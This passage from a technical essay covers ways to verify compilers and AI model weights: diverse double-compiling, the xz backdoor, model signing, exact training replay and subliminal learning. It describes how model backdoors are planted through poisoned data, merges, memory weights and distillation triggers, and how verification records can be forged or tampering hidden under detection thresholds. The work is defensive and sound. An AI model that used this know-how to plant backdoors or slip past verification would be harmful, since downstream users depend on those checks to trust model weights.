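Stage 1 looks very different from the honest suspect but follows the same rule, so stage 2 matches the honest suspect. Stage 2 does not match the corrupted suspect, because the hidden 11 was never in the source and the trusted compiler did not add it.

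### What the theorem says

In Wheeler's notation, slightly simplified,

stage 1 = compile(parent's source, trusted compiler)

stage 2 = compile(suspect's source, stage 1)

and the main theorem is

if stage 2 = suspect executable, then the suspect executable exactly corresponds to the suspect's source

"Exactly corresponds" means that the executable does what the source specifies and nothing else. The proof depends on two substantive assumptions: that the trusted compiler translates the parent's source accurately, and that the parent's source describes a compiler that will translate the suspect's source accurately. Together they imply that stage 1 translates the suspect's source accurately, so stage 2 corresponds to that source. If the suspect executable has the same bits as stage 2, it must correspond too.

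A match clears the suspect executable whatever its history, even if nobody knows who built it. However, the checker must obtain the files and compare them on a system that does not tamper with them. An infected operating system could show the checker a clean copy of the compiler and run a different one.

A second theorem shows that an uncorrupted suspect should match stage 2. It needs further assumptions, chiefly that the suspect came from the stated process and that the parent compiler always gives the same output for the same input. If stage 2 differs from the suspect, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the theorem doesn't identify which. The cause could be a backdoor, a bug or a wrong setting. Wheeler had one program find the proofs and another check every step, so the logic is very unlikely to be wrong, but the assumptions may not hold in a given case.

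The trusted compiler can be slow, full of bugs and even malicious towards other programs, as long as it compiles the parent's source correctly. DDC still needs one such compiler and can miss a backdoor if both compilers are compromised, as Silva and Pereira (2025) point out in *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers*. To hide the backdoor, the trusted compiler would need one that has exactly the same effect on the final file. An attacker usually can't know which compiler a checker will choose, and a checker can repeat the test with several. A compiler that was itself compiled with the suspect is a poor choice, since the suspect could have infected it.

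Silva and Pereira point out that even a mathematically verified compiler loses its guarantees if someone has tampered with its executable. They propose using simple rules to calculate one number from the source and another from the compiled program, then checking that the two match. So far this works only for a restricted C-like language.

### Tests on real compilers

Wheeler first tried DDC on tcc, a small C compiler, with the much larger GCC as the trusted compiler. He had good reason to think the tcc executable was clean, yet the files did not match. After much searching, he found two bugs. One made tcc use a longer form of some instructions when tcc had compiled itself, but not when GCC had compiled it. The other left two bytes unset whenever tcc stored a certain kind of number, so they contained whatever was already in memory. After he fixed both bugs, the files were identical.

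The next test used two versions of a small Lisp compiler written by Goerigk, one correct and one with a backdoor of Thompson's kind. Both compiled a factorial program correctly. Both also reproduced themselves when given the clean source, so the usual self-test could not distinguish them. DDC, using an existing Lisp system as the trusted compiler, produced a file identical to the correct version and different from the corrupted one. The differences included instructions that looked for a login program, which a correct compiler would not need.

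In the last test, Wheeler tried DDC on a compiler of industrial size. He built GCC 3.0.4 from its public source and checked it with Intel's C compiler. The files again differed at first, because the executable included the build folder's name and because GCC's build instructions reused one library from an earlier stage, although the documentation described a complete rebuild. After Wheeler used the same folder name and forced the library to rebuild, every bit matched. He checked only the C compiler and trusted the assembler, the linker and the operating system.

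These tests support the theorem, but they include only one known backdoor, in a very small compiler. They also show that a mismatch is weak evidence of an attack until someone has found its cause. None of the mismatches with tcc and GCC came from an attack, and tracing them took far longer than running the check.

### What a match leaves open

A match does not prove that the source is free of malicious code. If the source contains a backdoor, an accurate compiler will include it in both the suspect and stage 2. In 2003, for example, someone tried to add a backdoor to the Linux kernel with two lines of code that used a single equals sign where readers would expect a double one. If the developers had not noticed it, DDC would have confirmed that the resulting executable corresponded to its source.

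DDC therefore makes the source worth reading, but someone still has to read it. Wheeler also describes InterBase, a database program whose executables had contained, since 1994, an account with a fixed password and complete control over the database. Outside developers found the account by reading the source, within six months of its release in 2000.

The checker also needs to read the parent compiler's source. An attacker could put a self-copying backdoor into the source of version 2 of a compiler and delete it from the source of version 3. Version 3's executable would still contain the backdoor, because version 2 would insert it during compilation. Someone who read only the source of versions 1 and 3 would see nothing wrong. If the checker used version 2's source as the parent's source in DDC, stage 1 would also contain the backdoor, so the files would match. Wheeler advises repeating DDC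 with a trusted compiler for every release and reviewing each change to the source.

### The xz backdoor

In early 2024 a contributor using the name Jia Tan added a backdoor to xz, a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. Jia Tan had spent more than two years gaining the maintainer's trust and could publish releases. The attacker hid compiled code in the project's public repository, inside files that looked like damaged test data. The script that extracted the code was only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that Linux distributors download and build. When a distributor built xz, the script added the hidden code to a library that the remote login program loads on some systems. Someone with the attacker's secret key could then run commands on those machines.

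Reproducible builds alone would not have caught this. Distributors who started from the same release archive would all have run the script and obtained the same backdoored library. Their results would have matched because the attack was in the archive rather than in the build process.

Comparing the release archive with the repository would have revealed the altered script. But release archives of such projects normally contain generated files that the repository lacks, so a difference was not suspicious by itself, and someone would have had to read it to notice the attack. If the project had required that anyone could regenerate the archive from the repository, bit for bit, the altered script would have made that check fail. Building the library once from the repository and once from the archive would probably have exposed the attack too, since only the build from the archive would have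 contained the hidden code.

Diverse double-compiling would not have caught the backdoor, because the compiler had not been tampered with. Wheeler suggests extending the check from the compiler to the whole operating system when the system may be compromised, but this would also have missed the backdoor if the checker used the same archive. Wheeler counts build instructions as part of the source, so the backdoored library matched its source exactly by that definition.

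Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the attack after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published the finding on 29 March 2024. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers use. If Jia Tan had also put the script in the repository, every comparison of files would have passed, and only someone who read the script or noticed its effects could have found the backdoor.

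## Checking inherited weights by how they were made

Someone who downloads weights, like someone who downloads a compiled program, can ask whether the file was made from the stated materials by the stated process. The two cases correspond roughly as follows.

| Software | Model |
|---|---|
| Source code | Training data, training code, settings and random seed |
| Compiler | Training system, meaning the libraries and processors that do the calculations |
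| Executable | Weights |
| Other people's compiled libraries | Base model, donors and adapters |

Training data differs from source code in several ways. Reviewers can read source code line by line, but nobody can read hundreds of billions of tokens of training text. Only 25 poisoned examples were enough to create a working backdoor in one of Lelle's adapters. Source code also has a definite meaning that a compiler must preserve, so an executable is either right or wrong. Training data has no such meaning. Two untampered training runs with different seeds produce models that disagree on some inputs, and neither model is wrong.

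Models built from reused parts are also harder to check, because their "source" includes other people's weights. Verifying the last fine-tuning step does not verify the base model, so each parent in the lineage needs its own check.

### Hashes and signatures

The weakest check, which also takes the least effort, is to confirm that a file is the one its publisher released. The publisher calculates a hash from the file's contents, a short code that in practice changes if the file changes at all, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can then check the file against the signed hash.

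*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes three kinds of signed claim: that a file is unchanged, that a certain process made it from certain inputs, and that it has some property, such as a test score. For the second and third kinds, the signature proves who made the claim but not that the claim is true. A signature does protect users against a hub or mirror that alters the file.

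A model release usually contains several files, and CoSAI recommends signing a single manifest, a list of hashes that covers all of them. Publishers who sign only the weights leave the other files open to tampering. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and settings that accompany a model. Signing and checking the whole bundle would prevent the attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do this.

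The same problem can arise within the weights. In the BadEngram attack on Qwen, the backdoor was in the fusion weights of the model's memory component, so hashes of the backbone and the memory table would have matched the originals. Fogel and colleagues therefore built a verifier that checks the publisher's signature, recalculates the hash of every file and refuses to load the model if any file is missing, added or changed. If the memory comes as a separate file, the manifest also ties it to one version of the backbone. The verifier accepted the original Qwen model, rejected the attacked one and identified exactly the six groups of weights the attack had changed.

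The verifier can't detect a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it, or changes made after loading. Fogel and colleagues also describe an attacker who alters the files in a compromised registry and signs them again. The verifier detects this only if the user requires the original publisher's key.

Signing tools exist, but few users benefit from them automatically. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF has also worked with Google's hub Kaggle on a prototype that signs models as people upload them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that operators receiving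 models still have to set up signature checks by hand.

### Recomputing a merge or graft

A merged model is a new file, so its hash differs from those of its donors, and their signatures don't cover it. But merging is arithmetic, so anyone with the same files and the recipe can repeat it. The recipe must include the exact base and donor files, the method, the coefficients, the numerical precision and the program version, plus the random seed for a method such as DARE.

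In the first section's example, a simple average gave a merged weight of 0.65. If that weight is 0.70 in the published merge, either the recipe is wrong or someone changed the weight. Grafts are easier to check, because every copied weight must equal the donor's and every other weight must equal the original target's.

Recomputing the weights exposes a developer who adds a backdoor while combining the parts, but not a bad donor. Recomputing a merge that contains a BadMerging or SMOKE donor gives the same backdoored model, bit for bit. Recomputing a vocabulary transplant likewise reproduces a breaker token.

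Quantisation, which rounds weights to a lower precision, is a simple computation but can be hard to repeat exactly in practice. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. Of the 198 that contained usable files, none disclosed everything needed to reproduce its file. The original weights and calibration data were available for 148, but the format has no field for the compiler and processor settings.

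Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce the files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. They could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files from the published information alone. After they added two missing details, a compiler setting and the precision used for each group of weights, they exactly reproduced seven of eight files on ordinary PC processors and five of eight on Arm processors.

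The compiler setting determines whether the processor calculates a × b + c with one rounding or two. The results differ only in the last digit, but that difference can change the scale the program assigns to a whole block of weights. Fixing the setting gave identical files on all the platforms tested and raised perplexity by 0.06%.

An exact match rules out tampering that a near match can miss. Liu and Tsai found that evenly scattered tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could go unnoticed among harmless differences, and that their statistical test failed to detect a targeted edit to the embeddings. Even an exact match, however, doesn't show that the original weights were safe.

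Simple merges should be easier to reproduce than quantised files, because each new weight depends on only a few numbers and the program can add them in a fixed order. The main obstacle is likely to be incomplete recipes. A developer who publishes a merge can avoid this problem with almost no effort by listing the settings and the hashes of the donor files.

### Why training twice gives different weights

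Verifying a donor model itself means checking how it was trained. If the trainer publishes the data, code and seed, someone else could in principle repeat the training and compare the weights. In practice the weights usually differ, because computers round after each addition and the order of additions can vary between runs.

Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU combine the pieces in different orders.

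Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so these tiny differences can grow. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained models on three types of GPU with the same software, seed and settings, and the models diverged. Such models can have similar overall accuracy but give very different answers to individual inputs.

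Early verification methods therefore accepted approximate matches. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer saves the weights at intervals, and a verifier reruns the training between some of these saves and checks that the results are close to the saved weights. Srivastava and colleagues report that later researchers exploited this tolerance to forge records that passed.

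Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) use the fact that a model temporarily fits the data it has just seen unusually well. A verifier can test whether each saved version of the model shows this effect for the data the trainer claims to have used at that point. The method resists several known forgeries of proof-of-learning, but Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that it doesn't reliably detect extra, undeclared data. This gap is serious for backdoors, because a dishonest trainer can use every declared example and add a few secret ones.

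### Exact replay

Srivastava and colleagues eliminated the tolerance. Their trainer calculates at a higher precision than the model needs and rounds after each operation, which usually erases the differences between GPUs. Differences remain only when results fall near the midpoint between two rounded values. If one GPU gets 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such numbers, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

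With the log, an auditor on a different type of GPU gets exactly the same weights. Both sides hash the weights at regular intervals. If their final hashes differ, a binary search finds the first interval where they diverged, in about ten comparisons for 1,000 intervals. A third party then only has to rerun that interval to see who was wrong.

A dishonest trainer could falsify the log but would gain little control by doing so. The auditor needed at most about 25 corrections per step, and each correction is only a choice between two neighbouring values. The researchers argue that this isn't enough to plant a backdoor of the trainer's choice.

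A cryptographic proof of correct training would remove the need for an auditor, but it is still much too slow for large models. Srivastava and colleagues cite 22 minutes for one training step of a small image classifier on 16 pictures, compared with six seconds for their method.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters so that the training could be replayed exactly. The researchers, who work at the computing company Gensyn, wrote software that performs every operation in one fixed order on any supported processor. It also calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so different processors draw the same numbers. The company published the data, the code, a hash for each step and the weights at every hundredth step. Anyone can replay a step on a single machine, although the full training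 took 48 GPUs almost a month.

Liu and Sharma's method requires less from the verifier. During training, a program on the trainer's computer records a compact fingerprint of the weights and data at each update. It also repeats a random 1% of the updates to confirm that they followed the declared procedure. Outsiders can then check the resulting certificate without retraining anything.

| Method | Largest test | Cost to the trainer | What the checker relies on |
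|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 117 million parameters | 1.2–1.4 times the training time, about 20 MB of log per step | At least one honest auditor |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Pre-training, 1.6 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | About 5 times slower than ordinary software | Auditors who between them replay every step |
| Liu and Sharma | Timing runs, up to 2 billion parameters | Up to 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory | A sealed program that the trainer cannot forge |

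The fivefold slowdown leaves out the time spent hashing the weights. With a hash at every step, as in the published run, six machines processed 169,400 tokens per second, compared with 1,136,000 for ordinary software, so the run was 6.7 times slower. Gensyn hopes to remove most of the hashing time by hashing on the GPUs.

The method in the last row has low overhead, but it relies on the stronger assumption that the suspect trainer cannot alter the program that records the updates. The program runs on the trainer's own computer, and its only protection is obfuscated code, which a skilled attacker might get past.

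Random replay is also much better at catching repeated cheating than a single false step. If auditors check 1% of steps at random and the trainer cheats in 300 of them, the chance of catching at least one is 95%. If the trainer swaps in backdoored weights in one step, replay alone has a 1% chance of catching it. In their detection tests, Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared data evenly over the run, which makes it easier to catch. Replaying every step, as Gensyn proposes, would catch single false steps too, provided enough volunteers take part.

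Exact replay is promising for adapters because they take far less training than a base model. *ReplayAudit* (2026) tests selective replay on outsourced LoRA fine-tuning, mainly with models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Even a perfect audit of an adapter does not rule out hidden behaviours in the base model.

A successful replay proves that the declared data and procedure produced the weights. Replay therefore exposes secret training examples but not poisoned ones in the declared data, which produce the same backdoored weights each time. Publishing the data lets others search it, even years later, if someone finds a suspicious behaviour. Replay can also confirm that the trainer used a seed chosen by someone else, which blocks the undetectable backdoors hidden in a model's random numbers.

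### Diverse retraining

All these checks could miss a fault in the training system. If a corrupted library adds a backdoor to everything it trains, an auditor who uses the same library will reproduce the backdoor and report a match. Diverse double-compiling solves this problem for compilers by rebuilding the suspect compiler with an independent one. No one appears to have applied it to neural networks.

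Wheeler's method needs two different compilers to arrive at the same final file, which they do because the source code determines what that file should be. Training data doesn't determine a model's weights in the same way. If a checker retrains on the same data with independently written software, different processors and a new seed, the weights will differ even if everyone is honest, so the checker can compare only the two models' behaviour.

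Behaviour is much weaker evidence. Suppose the first training system secretly added a backdoor and the second did not. The models would respond differently to the trigger, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger would probably never see this. The tester would see ordinary differences between the models' outputs, which also occur when neither system adds a backdoor.

If the shared data contain the poisoned examples, both runs can learn the backdoor, and their agreement will be falsely reassuring. But they may learn it to different degrees, as Lelle's adapters did across random seeds, so a backdoor that is strong in one run and weak in another could come from either the shared data or a corrupted training system. Retraining on data from a different source would avoid the shared poison but introduce many more harmless differences between the models.

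Developers often use distillation, which means training a new model (the student) on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). This kind of training does resemble compiling a compiler. If a teacher's hidden trait can pass through outputs that look harmless, inspecting the student's training data will not reveal it, just as reading the compiler's source code did not reveal Thompson's backdoor.

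### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a student model can pick up a teacher model's preference from training data that doesn't mention it, and called this subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, a teacher that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers. The researchers filter out everything except the numbers and fine-tune a student on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then names owls more often than before. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference passed on when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen.

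A short calculation shows why a shared base matters. Let u be the teacher's weight update, and let g be the gradient of one output at the shared base's weights. To a first approximation, the update changes the output by g · u. A student that starts from the same weights and trains to match the teacher's output moves by η × (g · u) × g, where η depends on the step size. The product of this step with the teacher's update is

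η × (g · u)²

which is never negative. Training on any output therefore moves the student towards the teacher or at right angles to it, even if the output has nothing to do with owls. A student with different starting weights has a different gradient, so the product can have either sign, and the effects of many examples may largely cancel.

Later tests found that the shared base matters a great deal but isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small language models whose developers had published several versions, trained from different starting weights or with the data in a different order. They trained students on number sequences from teachers with an animal preference and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table gives the share of students that were more likely than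 every control to name the animal, and the median rise in that probability among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
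| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some cases differ greatly from the medians. The largest rise in the fourth row was 61.1 points, so separate training doesn't rule out a large transfer.

Results for larger models are similar but not fully consistent. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57–80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

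The effect can also be fragile within a single base model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on the rank of the LoRA adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's question. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% without a system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%. The title is too strong, however, because Tang and colleagues observed transfer in a small model when they trained all its weights.

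Preferences for animals are much simpler than backdoors. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. A student with the same base model, trained only on the teacher's number sequences, answered such prompts in French 23.5% of the time and never did so for prompts with a man's name. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), however, reports that a backdoor affecting refusals did not pass through number sequences.

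*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* summarises earlier evidence that standard backdoors mostly fail to survive distillation, because their triggers are too rare in the text the student model sees. An attacker can get around this by building the trigger from common words. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), backdoors of this kind passed to students trained on clean datasets, most strongly when the attacker had guessed which dataset the developer would use.

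### What this means for diversity as a check

These findings are a good reason to take teachers and students from different bases. In the cat experiment, doing so reduced the transferred preference from more than half of the answers to a few percent. The findings are much weaker support for using diverse retraining to test for backdoors, because most of the experiments passed on simple preferences through numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites other researchers who found that natural-language text can carry preferences between model families. Using a different base also doesn't protect against poisoned examples in the original training data.

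Two models from different companies may also be less independent than they seem. If both companies trained on the outputs of the same popular model, both of their models could have inherited a trait from it. Checking this requires records of where the training data came from, which publishers often don't release.

Comparing students with different base models could still help locate the source of a trait that someone has already noticed. A developer could train two students on the suspect teacher's outputs, one from the teacher's own base and one from an unrelated base. For each base, the developer would also train a control student on a clean teacher's outputs. If only the related student picks up the trait, the likely cause is a subliminal signal that depends on the shared base. If both students pick it up, the outputs probably contain something that any model can learn, and the developer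 should search the text.
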